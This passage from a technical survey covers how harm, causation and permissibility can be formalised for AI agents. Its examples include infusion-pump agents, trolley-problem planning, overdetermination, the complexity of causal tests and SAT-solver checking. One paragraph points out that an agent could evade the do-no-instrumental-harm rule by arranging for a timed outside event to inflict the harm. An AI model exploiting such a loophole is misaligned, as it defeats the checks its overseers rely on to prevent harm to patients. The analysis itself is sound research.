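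Koch and colleagues also respond to the objection that counterfactual utilities are incoherent. Gelman and Mikhaeil say that these utilities violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under risk, and Sawant and Stensrud give an example in which comparing three tuberculosis treatments in pairs produces a circular ranking. Koch and colleagues prove that maximising an expected counterfactual utility satisfies all the axioms if we define preferences over complete sets of possible outcomes, including those that did not happen. Violations appear only when we translate these preferences back into ones over actual outcomes, and one way of translating them never produces a circular ranking. A person can therefore consistently care about what would have happened, but the proof does not establish whether a hospital should act on such preferences when it cannot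 measure what they depend on.

Some of the critics doubt that there is a fact about whether the second gun would have fired, since perhaps nothing determines this before someone pulls the trigger. Gelman and Mikhaeil propose treating each person's outcomes as random and applying the utility to each option's chance of success. This favours the seven-chamber gun, because it has the higher survival rate. Koch and colleagues respond that there is more than one way to carry out the proposal. The original utility difference can be written as 0.5 × (1 − y₀) × y₁ − y₀ × (1 − y₁), where y₀ and y₁ are 1 for survival with the six-chamber and seven-chamber guns respectively. Substituting the survival probabilities for y₀ and y₁ gives −1/21, which again favours the six-chamber gun. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) proposes a compromise between Pearl and Dawid that generalises Pearl's counterfactuals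 so that they no longer require every outcome to be determined in advance.

Using average utility avoids the measurement problem, but someone must still judge how much each outcome is worth. Sawant and Stensrud show that their three tuberculosis treatments can be ranked in any order, depending on the numbers assigned to the six outcomes. On one scale, from 0 for death to 10 for a full cure, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. Another scale ranks the outcomes the same way but reverses the order of the treatments.

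A middle course is to penalise only what experiments can measure. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove that data from a well-run experiment can determine an expected counterfactual loss only if the loss is a sum of terms that each involve one possible outcome. Their example is a judge who can release an arrestee, order supervision or detain the arrestee until trial. The loss can include a penalty for detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released, because that penalty depends only on what would happen after release. It cannot include an extra penalty for a crime that follows release but that supervision would have prevented, because that penalty depends on what would happen under both release and supervision.

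By the same reasoning, a hospital could penalise an agent for treating patients who would have recovered untreated, but not for killing such patients. The penalty for unnecessary treatment would discourage some of the same decisions, but it would be equal for treatments 1 and 2, because half the patients would have recovered anyway in both cases. Koch and Imai show that with only two options, a measurable loss of this kind always ranks policies the same way as some ordinary loss based on actual outcomes. With three or more options, it can rank policies in ways that no ordinary loss can.

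On this evidence, the most defensible rule for an agent that gives drugs is to compare average results first, then use expected harm to choose between options whose averages are close. Preferring treatment 1 to treatment 2 then causes no extra deaths, even if the doctors are wrong about the mechanism. A large λ is harder to defend, because the agent would give up measurable recoveries to avoid harms whose number depends on an assumption.

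### What an observer can infer about an agent

Suppose a company supplies the pump agent without revealing how it works. A hospital might want to know how much harm the agent itself expects its decisions to cause. Bellot and colleagues ask how much an observer could learn about this by watching what the agent does and what happens afterwards.

They assume that the agent chooses as if it had a causal model of the world and maximised expected utility within it. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its predictions about the effects of each decision match what happens in the environment where the observer watches it. The observer then knows the success rate the agent predicts for each decision, but not which pairs of outcomes the agent expects for the same patient under different decisions.

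This is the same problem as in the randomised trial, so the Tian–Pearl bounds apply to the agent's beliefs. (The formula printed in the paper instead bounds the chance that a patient would do well under both decisions.) If an agent gives treatment 1 or treatment 2, its behaviour is consistent with expecting to harm anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. The range narrows when an action rarely ends badly. If 99% of patients recover after a treatment, the agent cannot expect to harm more than 1% of them.

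An observer learns even less about fairness. Bellot and colleagues consider whether the agent believes that a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group, such as another race or gender. Utility runs from 0 to 1, and whatever behaviour the observer sees, the difference in utility that the agent expects between the groups could lie anywhere in a range of width 1. That range always includes zero, which means perfect fairness, so observation alone can never show that the agent intends to be unfair.

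An observer also can't always predict what an AI will do in a new situation. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments whose effects depend on blood pressure, and doctors then start giving patients a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a new level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that both fit everything the observer has seen so far. In one model, the success rates after the change are 20% for the first treatment and 80% for the second. In the other, they are 80% and 40%. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

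These limits arise partly because the agent is assumed to care only about expected utility, so its beliefs about harm don't affect what it does. But if an agent known to penalise harm consistently chose treatment 1 over treatment 2 despite their equal recovery rates, an observer could conclude that it expected treatment 2 to do more harm, though the observer still wouldn't know whether that belief was true.

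## Checking a whole plan for harm

The examples so far mostly concern a single choice, such as whether to give a dose. AI agents usually carry out plans, which are sequences of actions that lead to a goal, and the harm in a plan may not show in any one step. Switching off an interlock hurts nobody at the time. A surgeon's first cut hurts the patient, but the rest of the operation repairs the damage. A program that judged each step by its immediate effects would let an agent switch off the interlock and would stop the surgeon from making the first cut.

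In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel make the same point about utility. An agent that has to justify every action separately can never accept a temporary loss that leads to a larger gain. They proposed judging the plan as a whole and worked out how to do so under several ethical principles. The proposal appeared at a workshop in 2018, at a conference in 2019 and in a journal in 2020.

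### Facts, actions and outside events

A planning program, or planner, receives a description of the world and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The description that Lindner and colleagues use has four parts:

- Facts describe the world at one moment, such as "the lever points left". A complete set of facts is a state.
- Actions are what the agent can do. Each has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which may depend on the circumstances.
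- Outside events happen at fixed times if their own conditions hold, without any action by the agent.
- Moral values are numbers attached to facts and to the agent's actions. A negative number means bad, 0 means neutral and a positive number means good.

The value of a final state is the sum of the values of its facts. Actions also have their own values because, under some ethical theories, an act such as pushing someone off a bridge is wrong regardless of its consequences.

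The program removes an action and runs the rest of the plan again to find out what would have happened without it. Often a later action can then no longer be carried out. For example, an agent that never unlocked the drug cabinet can't take a vial out of it. The program skips that action too and continues with the next. Outside events still occur at their set times, but their effects may change because the state is different.

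### The do-no-harm principle for plans

Under the do-no-harm principle, a plan is permissible if none of the bad facts in its final state would disappear if the agent skipped some of its actions. More exactly, let π be the plan and u the moral values:

for every fact f in the final state of π with u(f) < 0, f also holds in the final state of every plan π′ made by skipping some of the actions in π

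In Lindner and colleagues' model of the trolley problem, the agent can pull a lever at time 0, and the trolley's movements at times 1 and 2 are outside events.

| | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pulls the lever | Lever points left | Trolley takes the left track | One man dies |
| The agent skips this | Lever points right | Trolley takes the right track | Five men die |

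The plan "pull the lever" ends with one bad fact, the man's death. The man survives if the agent skips the action, so the plan is impermissible. Doing nothing is permissible, even though five men die, because an empty plan contains no actions to skip.

For the same reason, the principle allows the agent's silence in case 4. It forbids switching off the interlock in case 5, because skipping that action would spare the patient. The two cases have the same causal structure, but the planning model gives every action the alternative of doing nothing, which the equations lack. The planning model also has the usual difficulty with continuous control. If a steady rate becomes toxic, the only action to skip is the original command, and without it the patient might never have received the drug.

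The principle applies only to the final state, so it permits the surgeon's cut if the wound has healed by the end. That is too lenient for a harm such as severe pain, which matters even when it passes. To fix this, Lindner and colleagues add a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true from then on, such as "the patient has been in severe pain".

### Forbidding inaction, or only harm as a means

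The Asimovian principle is named after Asimov's law against allowing harm through inaction. A plan is impermissible under this principle if its final state contains a bad fact that some available plan would have avoided, even a plan with quite different actions. Shortened versions of the plan are among the available plans, so every plan that passes this test also passes the do-no-harm test.

In the switch version of the trolley problem, neither option passes. Pulling the lever kills a man who would have lived if the agent had done nothing, and doing nothing leads to five deaths that pulling the lever would have prevented. Neither option passes in the footbridge version either, where the agent can save the five only by pushing a big man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which kills him. The principle applies to each death separately and doesn't compare one death with five, so it gives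 no guidance whenever preventing one harm means accepting another.

A more permissive rule, the do-no-instrumental-harm principle, allows harm as a side effect but not as a means to the agent's goal. To test whether a bad fact is a means, the program deletes it from the effects of one or more actions and runs the plan again. If the plan no longer reaches its goal, the bad fact was a means. On the footbridge, deleting "the man lies dead on the track" from the effects of the push leaves him standing on the bridge. Nothing then stops the trolley from killing the five, so his death is a means of saving them. At the switch, the five survive whether or not the man on the other track dies, so his death is a side effect.

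| Principle | Pull the lever | Do nothing at the switch | Push the man | Do nothing on the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bad acts | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do no harm | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No harm as a means | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |

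The utilitarian principle permits only plans that end in the best state the agent could reach. In both stories the final state is worth 4 if the agent acts and −4 if it does not, so the principle permits acting in both. The rule against bad acts forbids the push because Lindner and colleagues gave pushing a value of −1. They also formalise the doctrine of double effect, which combines the rules against bad acts and against harm as a means. It adds conditions on the agent's goals and on the value of the final state. The doctrine permits pulling the lever but forbids the push, which violates two of its conditions.

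The rule against harm as a means matches what many people think about the two stories, but its result in the footbridge story depends on how the programmer described the man. A single fact, "dead on the track", covers both where he is and whether he is alive. If the model had separate facts for his position and his death, deleting the death would leave a living man on the track. He would still stop the trolley, so his death would count as a side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intention has the same weakness.

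The program deletes effects only from the agent's own actions, so harm inflicted by an outside event can never count as a means. In the trolley problem with the loop of track, an outside event makes the trolley hit the man, so the rule permits the agent to divert the trolley. An agent could therefore evade the rule by arranging for a timed event to do whatever harm its goal requires.

### Why the test has to skip combinations

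Neither skipping one action at a time nor comparing the plan only with doing nothing is enough to check it for harm, though both would be much quicker. Suppose the nurse is about to give the patient an overdose. The pump agent plans to sound the alarm, which will stop the nurse, and then give an overdose through line 1 and another through line 2. Either overdose alone is enough to injure the patient.

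| Actions the agent keeps | Patient |
|---|---|
| Alarm, dose 1, dose 2 | Injured |
| Alarm, dose 1 | Injured |
| Alarm, dose 2 | Injured |
| Dose 1, dose 2 | Injured |
| Dose 1 | Injured |
| Dose 2 | Injured |
| None | Injured by the nurse |
| Alarm | Unhurt |

Skipping any single action leaves the patient injured, and so does skipping all three. Of the eight combinations, only keeping the alarm and skipping both doses shows that the agent did harm. Testing whether something is a means to a goal also requires checking combinations. In Lindner and colleagues' example, a plan switches on an electric light and lights a candle to make an object visible. Light is a means to that goal, but the object stays visible unless the program deletes the light from both actions.

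Comparing a plan only with doing nothing would also bring back the problem of offsetting, as when the agent puts the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Lindner and colleagues consider a plan in which one action removes a harm that existed at the start and a later action restores it. The world ends up as it began, but skipping the later action would have left it better, so they count the plan as harmful. They contrast this with Weld and Etzioni's 1994 principle for planners, which accepts harm in the final state if it existed at the start.

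### When an outside event would have done the same harm

Checking what happens when combinations of actions are skipped detects harm when the agent's own actions duplicate each other, but not when an outside event duplicates them. Case 2, the preemption case, can be modeled as a planning problem in which the nurse's dose is an outside event at time 1 that happens only if nobody has already given the dose.

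| | Time 0 | Time 1 | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives the dose | Patient injured | Nurse does nothing | Injured |
| The agent skips this | Patient unhurt | Nurse gives the dose | Injured |

The plan has one action, and the bad fact holds whether or not the agent performs it. The do-no-harm principle therefore permits the dose. The Asimovian principle also permits it if the agent cannot stop the nurse. The same calculation permits an agent to kill anyone whom a timed event is about to kill, which is also how the but-for test fails.

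One repair is for the programmer to add a second bad fact, "injured by the agent", which becomes true when one of the agent's own actions injures the patient. In case 2 this fact is true if the agent gives the dose and false if it doesn't, so the plan is now impermissible. The repair also works in case 3, where the nurse gives a dose at the same moment as the agent.

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, use a record of this kind and drop the skipping. For them, a plan does harm if a bad fact holds at the end and one of the plan's actions had that fact as an effect. They give every bad fact a marker that starts off. An action that brings about the bad fact turns its marker on, and an action that removes the bad fact turns the marker off. The goal then also requires that no bad fact holds while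 its marker is on. Any ordinary planner that solves the modified problem returns a permissible plan, without running anything twice.

The drawback is that the marker registers only direct effects. In case 5, the direct cause of the injury is the nurse's dose rather than switching off the interlock, so this version permits the plan. It handles the trolley problem only because Krarup and colleagues' model makes the one man's death a built-in effect of pulling the lever, a shortcut that Sarmiento and colleagues criticised. A designer should keep the skipping test and add the marker to it, so that a plan fails if either the injury or "injured by the agent" is avoidable.

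The record has to be limited to harm that the agent itself inflicts. Suppose it instead included the cause of every death in detail. If a medical agent cured a patient's pneumonia and the patient later died of cancer, the record would include the bad fact "died of cancer". That fact would not have come about without the cure, because the patient would already have died of pneumonia. The principle would therefore forbid the cure.

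The other repair keeps outside events as they actually happened while the program skips the agent's actions. In case 2, the nurse did nothing. If the nurse still does nothing when the agent skips the dose, the patient is not injured, so the plan is impermissible. This repair extends the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to plans, with outside events as the variables held fixed.

However, the program must not always hold every event fixed. In the trolley problem, the trolley actually took the left track. If the program held that event fixed even when the agent left the lever alone, the man would die either way, and the program would permit pulling the lever. The program therefore has to try holding different sets of events, including none, and reject the plan if any choice makes the bad fact disappear. Recording detailed causes of death is still unsafe. With no events held, skipping the pneumonia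 cure makes "died of cancer" disappear, so the program would forbid the cure. If the bad fact is simply "the patient is dead", the program permits the cure, because without it the patient dies whichever events are held.

| Case | Skipping only | Krarup and colleagues' marker | Skipping, with a record | Skipping, with events held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain doing | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
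| 2. Preemption | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3. Overdetermination | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| 4. Failing to prevent | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 5. Removing a protection | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Holding events fixed does not help in case 3, because the nurse actually gave a dose, which injures the patient whether or not the agent gives one. The record does better in the table but fails in a mixture of cases 2 and 5. Suppose the agent switches off the interlock and the nurse's dose goes through, while a second nurse was ready to give the same dose through a line that has no interlock. The record stays blank because the agent injected nothing. If the agent had left the interlock on, the second nurse would have injured the patient, so the program detects the agent's part only if it holds fixed that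 the second nurse did nothing. A designer therefore needs both repairs to cover all these cases.

Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, give a quick way to find the plans that need this extra care. To check whether two events overdetermine an outcome, a program runs the history four times: as it happened, without one event, without the other, and without both. If the outcome disappears only in the last run, the two events overdetermine it. The running time grows in proportion to the number of time steps, and checking all pairs of events multiplies it by roughly the square of the number of events. In case 3, the two events are the agent's dose and the nurse's. In case 2, the nurse never gave a dose, so the program would need an event that did occur, such as the nurse coming on duty. The outcome also has to fall in the same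 time step in each run, so the program would miss a nurse who would have acted a few steps later, unless the model used longer time steps.

The program can tell from four runs that there was a backup, but not which event it was. To find out, it has to trace the chain of events behind each one and check whether something interrupted it. The 2025 paper distinguishes six kinds of overdetermination in this way, and the differences between them are slight. In one example, a collapsed bridge blocks a river and stops a boat, and a second bridge has collapsed further on. If the boat is defined to stop when there is an obstacle in front of it, the nearer bridge preempts the farther one, but if it is defined to stop when either bridge is down, both collapses contribute. The programmer chooses between these when writing the condition for the event, perhaps without noticing.

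The classification allows proofs about whole kinds of cases, which are better evidence than a few examples. The paper proves that in every preemption case it covers, the 2022 definition based on the NESS test picks out only the event whose chain ran to completion, and that in every duplicated case it picks out both events. A designer can check that a new situation belongs to one of these kinds instead of relying on its resemblance to an example already tried.

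### How hard it is to check a plan

Lindner and colleagues classify each principle by how the work of checking a plan grows with the size of the problem.

| Principle | Difficulty of checking a given plan |
|---|---|
| No bad acts | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm, no harm as a means, double effect | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian, Asimovian | PSPACE-complete |

Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. To check for bad acts, a program looks up the value of each action once, so doubling the length of a plan doubles the time needed to check it.

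For a problem in co-NP, there is a short proof whenever the answer is "no". If a plan does harm, the proof is a list of actions to skip, and one run without them confirms it. Showing that a plan does *no* harm may require ruling out every combination of skipped actions, and a plan with n actions has 2ⁿ of them. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in its class, and no known method solves such problems in polynomial time. Holding outside events fixed keeps the problem in co-NP, because the proof can list the events to hold as well as the actions to skip. But with m outside events, the number of combinations can rise to 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ.

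PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Checking a plan against the utilitarian or Asimovian principle is a PSPACE problem because the plan must be compared with everything else the agent could do, and a better plan might be exponentially long. The Asimovian principle makes checking as hard as planning because it forbids inaction when the agent could avoid a bad outcome. Any planning puzzle can be turned into a test of this principle by calling the unsolved state bad, so that doing nothing is impermissible exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

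To show that the do-no-harm check is hard, Lindner and colleagues turn a standard hard problem, 3SAT, into a question about a plan. 3SAT starts with a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies at least one alternative in every clause. The corresponding plan begins in a state where one bad fact holds and every variable is false, and it has four stages:

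1. For each variable, an action sets it to true. Skipping the action leaves it false, so choosing which actions to skip amounts to choosing truth values.
2. For each clause, an action marks it as satisfied if one of its alternatives holds.
3. An action removes the bad fact if every clause has a mark.
4. The last action brings the bad fact back.

The full plan ends badly because of the last action. Skipping that action helps only if the bad fact has gone by then, which requires values that satisfy every clause. The plan is therefore impermissible exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution, and a fast way of checking plans would also be a fast way of solving 3SAT. (In the printed proof, the action in stage 3 sets the bad fact instead of removing it, but the argument needs it to be removed.)

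These results describe the worst case. A plan that leaves no bad facts in its final state passes at once, and most plans that do harm probably fail on one of the first few combinations. Checking takes longest when a plan ends with a bad fact the agent did not cause, because the program has to try every combination before it can clear the plan.

### Searching for a permissible plan

*Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a student project at the University of Freiburg, measured how demanding this is in practice. The project used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates around a grid onto marked squares. Benninger added a cat, which dies if the player or a crate runs into it, and a train, which crashes if a crate is on its track when it passes.

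The planner builds up plans step by step and always extends the one with the lowest score. The usual score adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost. Benninger added a penalty for avoidable harm:

score = cost so far + weight × avoidable bad facts + estimated remaining cost

The number of avoidable bad facts is the most that any shortened version of the plan would have avoided. The penalty steers the search away from harm but doesn't exclude harmful steps, since a later action might undo the damage. Before returning a finished plan, the planner runs the full do-no-harm check on it.

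Benninger compared several ways of doing this on four problems, with a limit of 3,600 seconds. These are the search times in seconds with a standard method of estimating the remaining cost:

| Method | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore harm | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Full check at every step | 0.43 | 0.77 | Over 3,600 | Over 3,600 |
| Check at every step, stopping at the first avoidable harm | 0.015 | 0.68 | 0.25 | Over 3,600 |
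| Count all bad facts, then check finished plans | 0.011 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 775 |
| Check finished plans only | 0.010 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 809 |

On Problems 3 and 4, the planner that ignored harm found a 5-step plan that killed the cat. The shortest harmless plan that any method found had 22 steps. A plan of that length has 2²² = 4,194,304 shortened versions, counting the plan itself. A program that checks the plan so far for harm after every step has to examine at least 8,388,606 versions in total, even if it never tries a step outside the final plan.

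Problem 3 is easy for the planner that checks only finished plans because the correct plan leaves no bad facts. Problem 4 is the same puzzle with a train crash at the start that the player cannot prevent, so every finished plan contains a bad fact. The planner therefore has to try all four million versions of the correct plan before it can accept it. It rejected thousands of harmful plans quickly because it first tried the version in which the player does nothing and found that the cat would have lived.

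Counting every bad fact, whether or not the player caused it, guided the search about as well as any of the more careful methods. On Problem 4 this count was wrong in almost every state, but always by the same amount, so the error did not change which plans ranked best. The standard estimate of remaining cost was less useful because it did not include harm. After the planner rejected a plan that ran over the cat, the estimate still ranked nearly identical plans highly, such as waiting one step and then running over the cat.

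Benninger also found that the verdict can depend on how the programmer writes the actions. In a small example, a crate stands on the railway track from the start. The player walks two steps to the right, past the crate, and then pushes a different crate upwards onto its goal. The train hits the crate on the track. If the actions are written as "move right" and "push up" and the program skips the first step, the player ends up one square short and pushes the crate on the track out of the train's way. The crash was therefore avoidable, and the plan is impermissible. But if each action names its squares, as in "move right from square 2 to square 3", the remaining actions can't be carried out after the skip, so the crash looks unavoidable and the plan passes.

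Benninger treats the first answer as correct, and it is correct by the definition. But the player never touched the crate on the track, and the train would have crashed if the player had stood still. The plan fails only because some of its actions, carried out without the rest, would have saved the train by accident. Trying every combination catches the agent that gives two overdoses, but it also counts against agents that merely failed to perform an accidental rescue. A designer could reduce these errors by checking whether the bad fact would also have come about if the agent had done nothing, and sending such plans to a person instead of rejecting them. The program should not simply approve these plans, because they would include the one with the alarm and two overdoses.

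### Planning with chance and conflicting principles

Few researchers have built on the do-no-harm principle. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computing and listed only one framework that applied it, the one by Lindner and colleagues. Krarup and colleagues instead used their version to explain a robot's choice of plan. When a user asks why the robot chose one plan rather than another, the planner finds the alternative and explains how the two differ morally. In a user study, these explanations helped people understand the robot's principles.

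Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, object that Lindner and colleagues assume the result of every action is certain. Their own planner handles probabilities and can apply several moral theories at once. For each possible outcome of a plan, it checks whether someone looking back could fairly criticise the choice. A criticism counts only if another plan led to a better outcome under some theory and could also have been expected beforehand to do better. An agent that took a reasonable risk and was unlucky is therefore not at fault.

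Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. A delivery will arrive in two hours, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour that he waits, so he has an 84% chance of dying if he waits for it. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. Suppose the planner ranks a theory that counts deaths and a theory that forbids stealing equally. Every outcome of stealing is open to criticism for the theft, so stealing scores 1. Waiting is open to criticism only if Hal dies, so it scores 0.84. The planner chooses the plan with the lower score, which is waiting, although Hal is more than three times as likely to die if he waits than if he steals.

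The result depends heavily on how the designer divides up the theories. In a larger version with ten-minute steps, Kolker and colleagues treated Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare as two separate theories of equal rank. The planner chose to steal, and still did when they added the ban on stealing at the same rank. When they ranked Carla's welfare above Hal's, the planner chose to wait. Each run took less than a tenth of a second, but the problem was small, with only 286 combinations of state and time.

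This planner compares outcomes and probabilities but has no test for who caused a harm. In case 2, the patient suffers the same injury whether the agent gives the dose or leaves it to the nurse, so a theory based on the number of injuries provides no reason to object to the dose. The designer would have to add either a theory that forbids the act itself or one of the two repairs described above.

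## Keeping the causal test affordable

Adding a causal test to a planner makes it slower. The but-for test takes little computation, because a program only has to solve the equations once more for each alternative to what the agent did. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition takes far more. A program has to choose which variables to change, which to hold at their actual values and, if a variable has more than two values, what to change it to, and the numbers of options for these choices multiply.

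### Counting the runs

Suppose a model has n binary variables besides the outcome. The program can change each one, hold it, or let it follow its equation, which gives 3ⁿ arrangements. Of these, 2ⁿ change nothing, so the program doesn't need to run them. To test only whether the agent's action is a cause by itself, the program changes that variable and holds or frees each of the others, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ arrangements.

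| Variables besides the outcome | But-for test of one action | Is the action a cause by itself? | List every cause, including shared ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 run | 512 runs | 58,025 runs |
| 20 | 1 run | 524,288 runs | about 3.5 billion runs |
| 40 | 1 run | about 550 billion runs | about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ runs |

At a million runs per second, listing every cause takes a fraction of a second for 10 variables, about an hour for 20 and some 385,000 years for 40. The search takes even longer when variables have more values. By the count in *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025), a variable with five values has six possible states in the search, so ten such variables produce about 60 million arrangements.

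Many of these runs are unnecessary. A variable that the agent's action doesn't affect keeps its actual value anyway, so holding it there changes nothing. The test only needs to hold variables on a route from the action to the outcome. In case 2 the only such variable is N, the nurse's dose, so two runs are enough, however many other variables the hospital's model contains.

The search is unnecessary when the graph has only one route from the action to the injury. Holding any variable on that route fixed blocks the action's effect, so the but-for test alone is enough to determine whether the action is a cause. Preemption requires at least two routes, such as the direct one from the agent's dose to the injury and the one through the nurse.

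### How hard each version is in the worst case

Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz classified the computational complexity of the original version in 2002. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues classified the updated version in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014), and Halpern classified the modified version.

| Version | Cause with one variable | Cause of any size |
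|---|---|---|
| Original | NP-complete if all variables are binary, otherwise Σ₂ᴾ-complete | The same, since every cause is a single variable |
| Updated | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | NP-complete | DP-complete |

For a problem in NP, every "yes" answer has a short proof. Here the proof is an alternative value for the action and a list of variables to hold fixed, and one run confirms it. Finding the list may mean trying every combination of variables.

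A DP problem combines an NP question with a co-NP question. Here, the program must find a list that works for the whole cause (the NP part) and show that no list works for any smaller part of it (the co-NP part).

For problems in Σ₂ᴾ, even a correct guess is hard to confirm. The older versions let the program set variables to values they never had, then require the outcome to survive a set of further changes, and the program has to check every one. Problems in D₂ᴾ also require a search for smaller causes. Eiter and Lukasiewicz showed that the original version can skip the further changes when all variables are binary. The updated version still has to check them, because it also requires the outcome to hold under every part of the supposition. That requirement stopped the loaded but unfired gun from counting as a cause, but it makes the test take longer to compute.

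Halpern's proof for the modified version shows where the difficulty comes from. Its argument can be put in terms of a master switch and many small ones, all of them off. Each small switch follows the master unless something holds it off, and a pump runs if the master is on and the small switches satisfy some logical formula. To show that the master being off is a cause of the pump standing still, the program has to find small switches to hold off so that the others, turning on with the master, satisfy the formula. Choosing which switches to hold off amounts to choosing truth values for the formula's variables, so a fast causal test would also be a fast way to tell whether any such formula can be satisfied.

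The modified version seems to need the least computation, but a rule for AI agents has to test whether an action is *part* of any cause. Otherwise, both the agent and the nurse in case 3 will be cleared. The program then has to find a set containing the action such that, for every smaller set, no list of held variables removes the outcome. This problem has the same form as the problems in Σ₂ᴾ, so the modified version may lose much of its computational advantage.

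Computing the degree of responsibility takes only a few more causal queries. The program checks whether the degree is at least some value, halves the range, and repeats, so a model with 1,000 variables needs about ten queries. The degree of blame requires an answer for every situation the agent considered possible, but these queries are independent, so a computer can run them in parallel. Chockler and Halpern worked out both results for the original version of the causal test. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues found the same pattern for the updated version, though its queries are harder to answer.

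### Will the models be small?

Beckers and colleagues accept that deciding whether an action did harm is at least as hard as deciding what caused the outcome. They doubt this will matter in practice because they expect models of harm to have few variables, each with few values, so a program can check every possibility. When an action affects many people, they expect one small model to describe each of them. Richens and colleagues reply that this restricts the definition to situations with a few low-dimensional variables and makes it unsuitable for complex domains.

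The causal test is manageable for the hospital cases, the car that hit the fence and the dispute over the missed tumour because each has only a handful of variables. A policy for 1,000 patients is also manageable if a program can run a small model once for each patient, but not if the patients infect one another or compete for the same ventilators.

Models of real accidents can be too large to check exhaustively. *From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) mentions a 95-factor model of the 2002 mid-air collision over Germany, for which there could be up to 10²⁸ sets of variables to hold fixed. A network that generates brain scans is even harder to check because it has a variable for every point in the image, and each one varies continuously.

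Continuous values do not by themselves make the test impractical. The number of variables between the action and the outcome matters more. In the model of aripiprazole, the dose affects the symptoms by a single route, so there is nothing to hold fixed. To check condition H2, a program only has to determine whether some other dose would have suited that patient better, which it can read off a curve.

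Richens and colleagues' measure needs just two runs, because the analyst has already chosen the default action and which causal routes count. This reduces computation, but it replaces part of the search with a human judgement that someone has to repeat whenever the situation changes.

An agent choosing what to do also runs the test far more often than a court does. With ten options, 1,000 possible situations and 20 binary variables besides the outcome, exhaustive checking takes about 5 billion runs, or an hour and a half at a million runs per second. If each test took a millisecond, all 10,000 tests would take ten seconds.

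### Using a logic solver

A millisecond per test is realistic for models of moderate size. Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner (2019), in *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving*, translate AC2, the main clause of the modified definition, into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. In case 2, the formula requires four things at once:

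1. ¬D: the patient is not injured.
2. ¬A: the agent's dose has the opposite of its actual value.
3. (N ↔ ¬A) ∨ ¬N: the nurse's dose either follows its equation or keeps its actual value of 0.
4. D ↔ (A ∨ N): the injury follows its equation.

The solver finds A = 0, N = 0, D = 0. These values violate the nurse's equation, so N is the variable to hold fixed, and the agent's dose is a cause. In case 3, the nurse and the agent give doses at the same moment, so N stays 1 whatever the agent does. The patient is then injured, which contradicts the first requirement, so the formula has no solution and the agent's dose is not a cause by itself.

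The third line replaces the search through sets of held variables. Each variable contributes one such clause, and the solver determines which variables to hold while solving the formula. SAT solvers still take exponential time on the worst formulas, but decades of engineering have made them fast on many practical ones.

| Model | Variables | Trying every set | SAT solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a company's master key, three suspects | 36 | No answer within five minutes for most queries | About 1 millisecond |
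| Binary tree | 4,095 | No answer | 3 to 7 seconds |
| Binary tree joined to a small model of another shape | 4,103 | No answer | 4 to 8 seconds |

The plain tree is an easier test than its size suggests. Each input reaches the outcome by only one route, so no cause requires holding another variable fixed. The joined model is better evidence because its causes require holding four or five variables fixed.

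The solver's list of variables held fixed is usually longer than necessary. This does not affect a yes-or-no verdict, but the degree of responsibility depends on the shortest list. Finding that list raised the time for one query on the joined model from about 4 seconds to 15.

Causes with several members were harder to check. To show that a cause had no unnecessary members, the 2019 program listed every solution of a second formula. On a later set of 224 queries about larger models, it answered 187 and ran out of memory or reached a two-hour limit on the rest. Ibrahim and Pretschner replaced the list with an optimisation problem, in which the solver looks for the solution that changes the fewest members of a proposed cause. This method answered every query in under 100 seconds, on models with up to 8,207 variables. One query that had taken 113 minutes now took less than five seconds.

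The choice of candidates needs care because it affects which causes the solver returns. Suppose an interlock would have blocked both doses in case 3, but someone had switched it off. If a designer lists both doses and the switch as candidates, the solver returns only the switch, since changing that one variable is enough to spare the patient. It omits the doses, although together they are also a cause. The solver returns the doses if the designer removes the switch from the list.

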